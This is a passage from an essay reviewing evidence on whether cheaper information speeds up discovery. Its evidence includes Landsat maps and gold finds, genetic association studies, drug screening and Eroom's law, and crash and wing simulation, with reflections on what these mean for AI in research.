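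Their conclusion is limited because companies may have moved people from local projects to dispersed ones, which could hide a modest improvement in local work. Most sites had also been online for no more than three years, which is a short time in industrial research. Still, of the network studies, this one is the most similar to using AI as a reading tool, and easier reading on its own had no visible effect on invention. The comparison is imperfect because AI can also reason about what it retrieves and predict the results of tests.

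### Satellite maps and gold

The effect of information was much larger in the search for gold. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, with agriculture in mind. Each image covered a square of land 185 kilometres across, and a public data centre sold the images to anyone for $10 to $50. The images showed long faults and other lines in the Earth's crust, along which minerals often collect, including some that were missing from existing maps. They were too coarse to show the deposits themselves.

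Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, estimates that mapping a region with Landsat nearly doubled its rate of significant gold discoveries. New entrants' share of discoveries also rose from about 10% to 25%.

An earlier draft of the same study, Nagaraj's *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (2015), divides the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each the size of one satellite image, and matches them to 740 significant gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. Some blocks had a usable image in 1972, but others had none until a decade or more later, because tape recorders on the satellites broke down, clouds spoiled many pictures, and the mission's planners gave priority to the United States. The planners also avoided close contact with mining companies so as not to appear to favour them. The date of a block's first usable image therefore had little to do with changes in its prospects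 for gold.

In an average year, a company reported a significant discovery in about 0.19% of blocks. A clear image raised the chance by about 0.16 percentage points, or one or two additional discoveries a year per thousand blocks. Nagaraj also made a second estimate, using a region's usual cloudiness to predict when it would get a clear image. This put the increase at around 6.5 times, so much larger that he considers whether cloudiness is unsuitable for the purpose. Clear images do appear to increase discoveries, but the size of the effect is less certain.

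Mapped blocks began to have more discoveries than unmapped ones only about seven years after the first clear image, which Nagaraj regards as a reasonable period for finding gold. A company still had to study the region, collect samples, fly over it with instruments and drill. Landsat raised the number of successful searches, but there is no sign that it made individual searches quick.

### Why gold responded so strongly

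Gold exploration was well placed to benefit from satellite images, which were used at the start of the process. The industry already employed geologists and knew how to raise money for drilling, so it could act on a new map without first building the capacity to test it.

Success was also rare, with about one early drilling project in a thousand leading to a mine, according to *Public Geoscience Data*, a page from PDAC, the Canadian mineral exploration association. Prediction has the most room to help where few candidates pass, as in the product formula of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl. At these odds, a modest improvement in choosing where to look could double the number of discoveries, even though most projects would still fail.

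Finally, drilling is a test with high predictive validity. A rock sample from the right depth shows whether gold is there, although finding out whether a mine would be profitable takes further work. Early tests of a potential drug molecule are less conclusive.

The study measures discoveries, which come well before any gold reaches the market. Nagaraj cites costs of about $2 million a year for an early project and $5 million for advanced exploration, compared with up to $1.5 billion for developing a mine. The satellite images helped little with that last stage.

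Permission and property rights mattered as well. Nagaraj ranked regions by how favourable mining executives considered their laws and institutions. The effect of mapping was almost three times as strong where those conditions were good. This suggests that a map is worth more to a company that can expect to keep what it finds. However, the rankings come from a 2014 survey, decades after most of the discoveries, so the result depends on the rankings not having changed much.

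### Cheaper images for scientists

Landsat later produced a second natural experiment, in academic research. In 1985 the US government handed the programme to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing images. The government took the programme back in 1995, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed free sharing. A typical study needed about six images, so its image costs fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

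Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, collected about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. They compared places with many good images in the archive to places with few, reasoning that cheaper access should matter more where there were more images to buy. After 1995, the number of papers about the well-covered places tripled relative to the others. The number of highly cited papers increased sixfold, though from a very low base, so it is unlikely that all the new work was of poor quality.

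The web was spreading in the same years, and science was growing quickly in countries such as China, so the team also compared Landsat papers with more than 50,000 other papers in the Earth and environmental sciences. Landsat papers grew faster than these too.

The response was probably so large because, for a scientist who studies deforestation or the growth of cities, a satellite image is the measurement itself. Someone else had already paid for the satellite, and most of the remaining work was analysis. Cheaper images removed an expensive physical step, whereas e-mail had left a biologist's experiments as slow as before. Open data of this kind is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a laboratory if reading took less effort.

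Scientists at lower-ranked universities and in poorer countries increased their output most, and they often worked on places and subjects that others had neglected. Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of research on a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China's Sichuan province. Papers by newcomers to Landsat introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 in papers with at least one established user. Newcomers wrote more papers overall, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to cover a new place.

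Restricting access can have the opposite effect. Nagaraj and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Heidi Williams, who found that intellectual property restrictions on human gene sequences reduced follow-up research and the development of genetic tests. Ownership did not change the sequences, so the difference came from the terms of access.

Access to physical research materials seems to matter in a similar way. Ding and colleagues studied genetically engineered mice on which the chemical company DuPont held rights. After DuPont agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to relax its conditions, citations to the original mouse papers grew fastest at institutions that had not used the mice before. Even when research requires a physical material, a contract may be the main reason researchers lack it.

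### From relative gains to total progress

All these studies measure relative gains, which can badly overstate total progress if the information moves effort from one place to another. In this invented example, companies explore two equally promising regions, only one of which has been mapped.

| Discoveries per decade | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped region | 10 | 16 |
| Unmapped region | 10 | 8 |
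| Both | 20 | 24 |

The mapped region now has twice as many discoveries as the unmapped one. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 6 − (−2) = 8 discoveries, but the total has risen by only 4, or 20%. The estimate is too large because some companies moved their drills out of the unmapped region.

In Nagaraj's gold study, small companies made fewer discoveries after mapping than before in regions with the worst conditions for mining. The map can hardly have made the gold harder to find, and Nagaraj tentatively suggests that these companies moved their search to better-governed regions. The Landsat publications may also reflect a shift of effort, since a scientist who takes up satellite images may give up another project to do so. Nagaraj and colleagues state that their threefold increase is relative.

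On the other hand, such estimates are too small if the benefits spread, as when geologists apply what they learned in mapped regions to other regions. Aggregate data on science can't show whether networks and databases sped up discovery, because research productivity declined as they spread but might have declined faster without them.

It is easier to use these methods to study who benefits and what they work on, because both questions are about differences between groups. The evidence from BITNET and from academic use of Landsat fairly consistently shows that researchers outside the leading institutions gained most. It is also fairly clear that cheap data can draw people to neglected subjects, as free protein structure predictions might draw biologists to little-studied proteins.

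AI will be harder to study this way. BITNET took most of a decade to spread through American universities, and the universities that joined later served as a comparison group. When anyone can use an AI model on the day of its release, there is no such group, except where cost, law or local habits keep some researchers from using it.

### Genetic data and false leads

Drug research shows that free information can be slow to produce new treatments when it is difficult to judge. When scientists presented the first draft of the human genome in 2000, President Clinton said that it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. An executive at the biotechnology company Incyte expected researchers to understand the molecular basis of most human diseases within ten years. Hermosilla and Lemus (2019) recall these forecasts in *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science*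 and note that the revolution in treatment had still not come almost fifteen years after the genome was completed in 2003.

One of the main tools to come out of this work is the *genome-wide association study*. Researchers compare the DNA of people who have a disease with that of people who do not, and look for variants that are more common in the first group. They search the whole genome instead of starting from a theory about particular genes. Because this involves so many comparisons, many variants will differ by chance, so researchers accept an association only if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸, a million times stricter than the usual threshold of 0.05. They also try to repeat the finding in a second group of people.

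For a drug company, each association is a free prediction that a gene might make a good target. To study how companies respond, Tranchero (2023), in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, extracted the gene and disease from the text of patent applications and matched them to published associations. The average number of applications for a gene-disease pair more than doubled after a study reported the association.

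Many of these leads were wrong. The average study in Tranchero's data reported 14 new associations. He counts 12 of these as false positives because later, more powerful studies did not confirm them. Hermosilla and Lemus are more favourable and consider the published associations credible because of the strict threshold and the requirement to replicate each result. The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. Tranchero's count may be too high, since an unconfirmed association is not necessarily false. But even a much lower rate of false positives would be costly for a company that needs years to test each target.

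Over a third of the patent applications pursued false positives, and these investments did not lead to new drug molecules or highly cited patents. If companies had picked from the list at random, about 12 in 14 of their choices (86%) would have been false positives, so people in these companies were evidently able to tell good leads from bad.

Tranchero finds that the advantage went mostly to companies that had already researched the gene in question, even if they had studied it for another disease. These companies started fewer projects and chose better ones. Companies without that background responded more strongly to the published lists and were more likely to pursue a false lead. The companies with the advantage were those that could use basic science to judge whether an association made biological sense, not simply those that had invested or published a lot.

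This seems to contradict the gold study, in which newcomers gained the most. Part of the explanation may be that the small exploration companies were not novices. Nagaraj notes that they relied on what their founders had learned in earlier jobs, so many of them probably knew how to read a map and had only lacked access to one. Mistakes also cost exploration companies less. They can abandon a bad site after some sampling and drilling, but a drug company may not learn that its target was wrong until it has tested a molecule in several hundred patients.

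This kind of expertise is necessary, and a free database does not supply it. An AI system that can reason about biological mechanisms might do for an inexperienced company what in-house geneticists would have done. If so, the advantage Tranchero describes would shrink. His evidence concerns lists of statistical associations, which do not include such reasoning.

### When the biology is complicated

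Even a correct genetic association may be of little use. Hermosilla and Lemus asked whether genetic findings led companies to start work on new treatments. They counted 26,120 new therapies, covering 1,306 diseases, that entered the earliest stage of development between 2003 and 2012, and compared them with the number of genetic associations known for each disease at the time.

They measured a disease's complexity by how many genes contribute to it and by how many other diseases share those genes. A disease with many genetic causes can arise through many biological pathways, so blocking one of them may achieve little. If the same genes are involved in other diseases, a drug that acts on them is more likely to cause side effects.

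Accumulated genetic knowledge was strongly linked to new therapies for the simpler diseases. The link weakened as complexity increased, and for the most complex diseases it was not statistically significant. Hermosilla and Lemus checked for other explanations, but their method is weaker than the natural experiments above because no accident, such as the broken tape recorder, determined which diseases geneticists studied first. They also counted therapies at the start of development, years before anyone could know whether they would help patients.

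## The long-run record: high-throughput screening and falling research productivity

Drug companies could find leads cheaply long before they had genetic databases, because in the 1980s and 1990s they learned to make and test chemical compounds in huge numbers. Figures for their research spending and approved drugs go back to 1950, covering a far longer period than the studies of BITNET or Landsat. These figures show no sign that discovery sped up, and the average cost of a new drug kept rising until about 2010.

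### Making and testing compounds in bulk

*High-throughput screening* is the automated search for hits in a large collection of compounds. Researchers first design an *assay*, a standard test with a measurable signal, such as a glow that fades when a compound blocks the target protein. Robots put the protein and one compound into each well of a plastic plate, and a detector reads the plate. Early plates had 96 wells and later ones had 1,536, so a library of a million compounds fills about 650 of the later plates instead of more than 10,000 of the early ones. Researchers then retest the compounds with the strongest signals, because some interfere with the detector and do nothing to the protein.

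*Combinatorial chemistry* supplies many of the compounds. Chemists join a small set of building blocks in every possible combination instead of making each molecule separately. In one method they divide tiny plastic beads among 20 vessels and attach a different building block to the beads in each. They mix all the beads, divide them again and add a second block, then a third. Three rounds take 60 reactions and produce 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 different compounds.

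The tools of drug discovery became much cheaper and faster. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. By 2012, testing a library against a protein target cost a tenth of what it had in the mid-1990s. Working out a protein's structure with X-rays took at most a thousandth of the labour it had 50 years earlier, and DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s.

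Screening is one of the closest precedents for AI drug design. Like a predictive model, it gives the rest of drug development a quick and inexpensive indication of which molecules might work in patients. But screening is physical work, so it is not a pure case of cheaper information.

### Eroom's law

In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of new drugs the FDA approved each year by the industry's inflation-adjusted spending on research and development. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years, a fall of about 7% a year, or roughly a hundredfold over the period. They called this *Eroom's law*, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every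 two years.

Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that drug approvals stayed at around 20 to 30 a year until about 2010, while spending per drug grew.

The 2012 paper gives four causes for the decline. A new drug has to improve on a growing stock of good older drugs, which become very cheap when their patents expire. Scannell and his colleagues called this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since a new band would struggle if everyone could get the old records almost free. Regulators became more cautious, especially after the thalidomide disaster led to a stricter American law in 1962. Companies spent freely because returns were high for decades. Finally, researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug's chances of success in people.

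Only the last of these is a criticism of screening. The first could account for much of the decline. Generic drugs have risen from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% now, so companies have moved to diseases where earlier research failed.

### The partial recovery after 2010

The decline stopped around 2010. The table gives the FDA's recent approvals of novel drugs, meaning drugs never before approved or sold in the United States. The figures up to 2025 come from SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*, and the last comes from the FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026).

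| Year | Novel drugs approved |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 50 |
| 2022 | 37 |
| 2023 | 55 |
| 2024 | 50 |
| 2025 | 46 |
| 2026, to 9 October | 46 |

Approvals have therefore roughly doubled since the 2000s, but so has spending. Drugs per dollar seem to have stayed about level, which is how Scannell described the trend to Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*. In his earlier essay he called it a modest rise. Endpoints News' *Pharma R&D spending in the US more than doubles in a decade* reports that members of PhRMA, the main American trade group, spent $51 billion worldwide in 2013 and $102 billion in 2021, before adjusting for inflation. It finds no matching rise in approvals, which seems too harsh if the comparison is with the 20 to 30 approvals a year before 2010.

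The latest spending figures do not suggest a sudden change. Spending by the 16 largest companies fell about 4%, from $165 billion in 2024 to $159 billion in 2025, according to BioSpace's *Pharma R&D Spend Drops 3.6% as Pipeline Prioritizations Take Shape*. Approvals fell 8%, from 50 to 46. The spending totals leave out smaller companies, which discover many of the new drugs, so they cannot be used to extend the long series.

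Other measures are less encouraging. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials, estimates that a novel drug costs over $3.5 billion. It finds that efficiency has stabilised, but that too many drugs still fail in late trials for a lasting recovery. *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, by the consultancy Deloitte, uses a different method and a smaller group of companies. It estimates that the average cost of bringing a late-stage drug to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. The forecast return on research spending fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. Without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 return would have been 2.9%.

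Counting approvals also gives every drug equal weight. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 had a special status for rare diseases, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, and Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. But a drug for a rare and fatal disease may help each patient far more than another drug for high blood pressure.

The number of drug candidates grew faster than the number of approvals. Worldwide, 5,995 drugs were in development in 2001 and 23,875 in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years*. The total fell to 22,940 at the start of 2026, partly because the company that compiles it changed its methods. Many of these candidates are near-duplicates. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, reports that about a quarter of drug-target pairings in the 2024 pipeline involved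 just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. Candidates rose fourfold while approvals only doubled, which is roughly what the weak-link models predict when information adds candidates without improving their quality. The comparison is loose because the pipeline also includes approved drugs in trials for new uses.

### What the screens found

Industry-wide totals cannot show whether screening itself worked, but a few companies have published the results of their own campaigns. One of the best-known reports, *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007), describes GlaxoSmithKline's search for new antibiotics. After scientists sequenced the first bacterial genome in 1995, the company examined more than 300 bacterial genes as possible targets. Over seven years it ran 70 high-throughput screens, which produced only five leads.

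Payne and colleagues partly blamed the company's library, which had too few of the right kinds of molecule. Bacteria also have defences that a purified protein lacks. A compound may block an enzyme perfectly in a plastic well and still fail to kill the bacterium, because it cannot get through the cell wall or the cell pumps it out. The screen therefore measured real enzyme inhibition, but this was only weakly related to curing an infection.

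Macarron and colleagues (2011), in *Impact of high-throughput screening in biomedical research*, disputed the claim that screening had damaged the drug industry's productivity. They listed about a dozen approved drugs that began with a screening hit, including the diabetes drug sitagliptin, several cancer drugs, and maraviroc, which blocks a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Pfizer ran the screen for maraviroc in 1997, and chemists then spent years removing the first hit's faults, including a risk to the heart. The FDA approved the drug in 2007.

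The two reports are consistent. Antibiotics were an unusually hard case, and Payne and colleagues found that screens succeeded four or five times as often in other areas of medicine. The list of approved drugs shows that screening can start a successful project, but it omits the screens that failed and cannot show whether the same companies would have found similar drugs by other routes.

Maraviroc's ten-year timeline also affects how to interpret Eroom's law. Companies adopted large-scale screening mostly in the 1990s, so few drugs that began in a screen could have reached the market before about 2005. The series up to 2010 therefore includes only the first few years in which screening could have helped. Most of the decline happened earlier, so screening could not have caused or prevented it.

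### Why a better test can beat a larger library

Scannell and Bosley think that the industry improved the wrong part of the process. They treat drug research as a series of decisions about which candidates to keep, and calculate how often a decision to keep one turns out to be right. In their model, each candidate has a score on a cheap test and a true quality that only the final outcome reveals. They measure predictive validity as the correlation between the two, ρ. The test ranks candidates perfectly when ρ is 1 and is no better than choosing at random when ρ is 0.

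A simplified version of the model makes the point. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow a bell curve, and that a company picks the candidate with the highest score. On average,

true quality of the chosen candidate = ρ × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average top score among N candidates, and both quantities are in standard deviations above the mean. The top score rises slowly as the library grows, from about 3.2 with 1,000 candidates to about 4.4 with 100,000.

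| Correlation between score and true quality | Best of 1,000 | Best of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.68 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 3.9 |

With a correlation of 0.5, testing 100,000 compounds instead of 1,000 raises the quality of the chosen candidate from 1.6 to 2.2. A test with a correlation of about 0.68 achieves the same result with only 1,000 compounds. Even raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 improves the candidate slightly more than testing ten times as many compounds.

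Scannell and Bosley's full model addresses the harder problem of finding the very few candidates that would succeed in trials. Over much of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improves decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates. In some cases it can make up for a hundredfold difference in the number tested. They suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a 0.1 increase too small to notice, while everyone would consider a tenfold increase in throughput a major advance.

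The table also shows that large libraries are most valuable to companies that already have a good test. A hundredfold increase in screening adds about 0.2 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.2, but a full standard deviation when it is 0.9.

Adding more tests is a poor substitute for having a good one. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a company's candidates must pass four tests in a row, each set to accept the top tenth of the original candidates. When all the correlations are 0.9, the company screens 22 candidates for each true success, and 9% of those it selects are failures. When they are all 0.3, it screens about 739 per success, and 52% of those it selects are failures.

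A second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first test and only weakly with the outcome in patients. This is a danger for AI drug design. Researchers who train a model on an assay's results and then confirm its predictions with the same assay may gain confidence in a molecule without learning anything new about its effect on people.

The bell curves are a convenient assumption, though Scannell and Bosley often got similar results with other distributions. A more serious problem is that companies cannot measure the correlation precisely. To do so, they would have to give patients a large number of drugs, including many that had already failed in the laboratory.

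### How good tests go out of use

Scannell and Bosley argue that the industry has not simply adopted more valid tests because the best ones fall out of use once they have led to good drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked well in people. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so there is little profit in looking for more. Companies moved on to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which the available tests are poor at predicting whether a drug will work in people. Because these tests have not led to a cure, the diseases still need drugs and researchers keep using the tests.

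Older methods were slow but informative. Scannell told Lubroth about the search in the early 1970s for drugs to reduce stomach acid. The researchers tested some of their compounds in live animals, so they could measure acid production, how the body handled the drug and its side effects all at once. Each round was expensive and covered very few compounds. When companies later began by screening for tight binding to a single protein, they often found molecules with other faults they could not fix.

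Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is one of the exceptions among chronic diseases. Removing the ovaries of female rats causes bone loss much like that after menopause, and the rats' response to a drug predicts the response in women. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed.

The theory also fits the recovery after 2010. With genetic tests, researchers can now identify patients whose disease has a single, known cause and build a laboratory test around that cause. This works for some rare diseases and cancers, which account for many of the new approvals. It works less well for common diseases, which usually have many causes.

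This explanation is still a hypothesis. Nobody has measured the average validity of the industry's tests over time, and Scannell and Bosley infer its decline partly from the fall in productivity that the decline is supposed to explain. They criticise similar reasoning in the argument that researchers have already picked the "low-hanging fruit". Their explanation is better because it makes a prediction that researchers could check, that drugs will succeed more often in trials for diseases with more accurate tests. Osteoporosis is one supporting example, but a proper check would need many diseases.

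Companies also have weak incentives to fix the problem. They can patent a new molecule, but a better disease model mostly shows which targets are worth pursuing, and competitors can learn that for free once the first trial succeeds. Scannell therefore expects the private sector to invest too much in chemistry and too little in better disease models.

The same reasoning makes him cautious about AI. He told Lubroth that a model trained on data from poor laboratory tests will only produce wrong answers faster, but he is enthusiastic about companies that start with good human data and use AI to get more out of it. Shaywitz illustrates the gap between finding molecules and finding medicines. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

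### Research productivity in other fields

Research has also become less productive outside medicine. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) studied the whole American economy and several industries within it. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of some useful output divided by the number of researchers, so productivity falls if growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises.

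Their clearest case is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity halved roughly every ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Could AI slow science?* that Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in agriculture, measured by crop yields, and in medicine, measured by life expectancy. Research productivity across the whole economy halved about every 13 years, a figure that *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites against forecasts of rapid growth from AI.

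Chip designers do not need to run clinical trials or compete with free copies of old products, so the causes Scannell describes cannot explain the decline in every field. Chip research also used increasingly powerful computers, yet its productivity still fell.

This result depends heavily on the measure, however. Bloom and colleagues use percentage growth per researcher, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. If they had counted the transistors each researcher added, productivity would have risen enormously. Their measure is the right one for understanding economic growth, which is also a percentage. But a fall in it means that growth at a constant rate requires more and more researchers, not that researchers discover less in a year than their predecessors did.

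### More papers without faster progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar argument to science in general. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they find no measure by which progress has sped up to match. They call this the production-progress paradox, and they think AI is likely to make it worse.

Several kinds of evidence suggest that research productivity has fallen. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades between the 1910s and the 1980s, and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite a vast increase in researchers and funding. Another study found that about 90% of the winning discoveries in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, but only 50% had by 2015. A third found that a shrinking share of papers are "disruptive", meaning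 that later papers cite them without citing the earlier work they built on.

All of these measures have faults. Nobel committees may have a longer queue of deserving work. Citation habits have changed, and the disruption measure does not count AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system, as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge such problems. They think it is very clear that progress has slowed relative to the resources spent on it, but less clear that it has slowed in absolute terms. That seems right, and the relative slowdown is enough to show that more papers do not bring a proportional increase in discovery.

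Their explanation is that producing more papers may itself slow science down. Scientists can read only a limited number of papers a year. When too many are published in a field, researchers concentrate on well-known work, and new ideas are less likely to be noticed. Universities also reward researchers for the number of papers they publish, which favours safe projects. If this is correct, AI that makes papers easier to write will increase the number of papers without helping anyone recognise the important ones.

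Narayanan and Kapoor also found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. They cite a review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which had produced a clinically useful tool. They worry that accurate prediction could also help a wrong theory survive. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' positions well by adding ever more small circles to their orbits. The rival Sun-centred model was about equally accurate and won because it was simpler.

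The argument about attention is the most relevant to cheap information, but it assumes that people do the reading. An AI system can read every paper in a field, including those that nobody cites. It might relieve the shortage of attention, although Narayanan and Kapoor point out that existing search engines seem to direct readers to already popular papers. Also, most of the errors they describe come from researchers misapplying older machine learning. More capable systems may make fewer such mistakes and can help find them, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept.

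They are not convinced that the easy discoveries are simply used up. New instruments and ideas keep opening new fields, such as molecular biology and computer science, where easy discoveries are available again. This is a good reason to doubt that science as a whole must slow down. But new fields are less help to a company looking for an Alzheimer's drug, which cannot switch to an easier field without giving up its goal.

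### What might have happened without the new tools

As with the aggregate data on computer networks, the recorded fall in productivity can't show whether screening helped, because productivity might have fallen even faster without it. Suppose that harder diseases, stricter rules and better existing drugs would by themselves have halved productivity every seven years. Over 60 years, it would have fallen 380-fold. The actual fall was about a hundredfold, so the new tools would have made research nearly four times as productive as it would otherwise have been. If those same pressures would have halved productivity every nine years instead, they would explain the whole fall, and the tools would have had no effect.

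This defence of screening is harder to believe the larger the supposed benefit. If better tools had made research a hundred times as productive, the opposing pressures would have had to reduce productivity ten-thousandfold. A modest benefit is quite possible, but one in proportion to the 800-fold gain in making molecules is very unlikely.

Cheaper screening may have failed to raise research productivity because screening was not the weak link in drug development. Most of the cost of a new drug comes from failed projects, and the most expensive failures happen in human trials. Even free screening would save only the small share of the budget that companies spend on it, unless it also led to better drug candidates. Shaywitz and his co-authors compared equal improvements at different stages and found that raising the success rate in clinical trials, especially around Phase II, would help most.

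Scannell and Bosley report that drug candidates are more likely to fail in trials now than in the 1970s, and Scannell puts the failure rate at around 90%. This suggests that screening has not greatly improved the quality of candidates. But trials have also become harder to pass, because companies are attempting more difficult diseases and have to beat better existing drugs.

A comparison between diseases avoids some of these problems, because companies have used the same robots, libraries and sequencing machines on all of them. Approvals have risen most for rare diseases and cancers with a simple genetic cause, where laboratory tests represent the human illness well. This supports the view that cheap tools help when the test is good. But companies chose which diseases to work on, and drugs for rare diseases also benefit from smaller trials and special legal incentives, so the comparison can't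 isolate the effect of better tests.

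## Case histories: simulation in place of physical tests

High-throughput screening made a weak test cheaper. Car and aircraft makers have sometimes been able to drop a good physical test because a computer can calculate how a car body crumples or how air flows over a wing. They also know how long their projects took, so we can see from their history whether running fewer tests saves time overall. Materials scientists can now calculate which crystals should be stable, but few of those predictions have led to useful materials so far.

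### When to believe a simulation

*Validation* means comparing a model with measurements to see how accurately it represents the real world for a particular use. A program that accurately predicts a wing's drag in level flight may be wrong about the same wing in a fast dive, where the air separates from the surface. Tinoco (2009) warns in *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications*, a presentation on Boeing's methods, that a match at two or three conditions is misleading. Engineers need to see the program match measurements across many speeds, angles and designs.

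The measurements can also mislead. One Boeing team spent nearly a year trying to make a program reproduce the position of a shock wave on a wing, but the position depended so strongly on the exact speed and angle that a close match was never likely.

A stricter check is to publish the prediction before anyone makes the measurement. In 2006, a workshop compared calculations of how much a small fairing between wing and body would change an aircraft's drag. The programs were all considered validated, but their answers differed. Tinoco removed the results with an implausibly large region of separated air, which left a much narrower range. A NASA wind-tunnel test confirmed that range in October 2007. The prediction succeeded, but it needed experts who could tell which results to discard.

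### Crash tests

A crash simulation divides the car's structure into many small pieces, called finite elements, and calculates how each one bends and pushes on its neighbours. German carmakers began working on crash simulation in about 1970, according to Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt (*The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, 2006).

Until the early 1990s, engineers learned about crashes mainly by destroying prototypes. Alexander (2009) explains in *Value Proposition Development of Early Stage Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis* that they had to wait for a car with a realistic structure, which might arrive halfway through development. They then filmed the crash, worked out a solution and built another prototype to test it. A simulation can start much earlier and show parts of the structure that a camera cannot film.

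At first, simulation saved carmakers less than hoped. Stefan Thomke of Harvard Business School and Takahiro Fujimoto of the University of Tokyo analysed 72 car projects from the United States, Europe and Japan between 1980 and 1999. Thomke reports in *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, that the number of physical prototypes per project did not fall significantly. Western companies had more detailed crash models than their Japanese competitors but built at least as many prototypes.

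Thomke considers that new safety rules may have increased the need for tests, or that the savings may have come just after the study ended. His interviews also pointed to distrust of simulations among engineers who had learned from real crashes for decades. When managers paid for more simulations, these engineers built extra prototypes to check the results. Thomke sees much of this extra testing as waste, though he accepts that some simulations were poor substitutes for physical tests. The extra crashes also supplied validation data, so part of their cost was probably an investment in later trust.

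Better tools did not make the Western companies faster either. Japan's lead in development performance widened again during the 1990s. Some Japanese companies ran their first simulations within months of starting the car's layout, when changes still cost little. Their engineers also did more of the simulation themselves, while Western companies relied more on specialists. Thomke and Fujimoto's study of Toyota, *The effect of “front-loading” problem-solving on product development performance*, recommends a similar combination of quick simulations and late prototypes, which usually give more accurate results.

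Total development time did fall in the car industry. Alexander reports that five or six years was common into the 1980s, and that leading companies had cut this to as little as three by 2009. Simulation was only one of the causes, because companies had also started to design different parts of the car in parallel and to look for problems earlier. These effects are hard to separate, since simulation lets engineers look for crash problems before they have a prototype.

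By 2009, some companies crashed prototypes only for late checks and legally required tests. Simulation has now begun to replace the required tests too. BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026) reports that Germany's vehicle regulator accepts simulations as equivalent to certain physical crash tests. BMW had spent about twenty years checking its simulations against real crashes, and outside inspectors audited the method before the regulator accepted it.

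BMW ran about 90,000 crash simulations for its latest 7 Series, and a complex one takes around 30 hours on some 300 processors. No company would crash 90,000 cars, so nearly all of these simulations were additional tests rather than replacements for physical ones. They let engineers examine far more designs than before. Physical crash tests still follow the simulations. BMW is also training a model with the AI company Mistral to analyse its crash simulations, which have produced more than a petabyte of data (BMW Group, 2026).

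### Wings and wind tunnels

*Computational fluid dynamics* (CFD) is the calculation of how air or another fluid moves. Most programs divide the space around an aircraft into small cells and solve the equations of motion for all the cells together.

Boeing's figures show that it tested far fewer wings in wind tunnels for the 787 than for earlier aircraft. Tinoco gives 77 wings around 1980, when the company was developing the 767, and 11 for the 787 in the 2000s. Other company figures for the earlier period are lower. Boeing (2003) put the 767 at more than 50 wing configurations, and Boeing (2004) said that past programmes had tested as many as 60. The number fell by a factor of four to seven, depending on which figures are right. Meanwhile, the number of simulation runs rose 60-fold, according to a chart from Boeing (2008).

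In the search models of Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, better prediction can replace tests when only one design is needed, as with an aircraft's wing.

However, wind tunnel time fell much less than the number of wings tested. According to Tinoco, testing to settle the aircraft's shape fell by 50%, and Boeing still expected to use more than 15,000 hours of tunnel time on the 787.

According to Spalart and Venkatakrishnan (2016), in *On the role and challenges of CFD in the aerospace industry*, simulation is cheaper than a wind tunnel for trying a new shape, because even a slight change in a wing's twist requires a new physical model. Once that model exists, the tunnel is cheaper for measuring it at hundreds of combinations of speed and angle.

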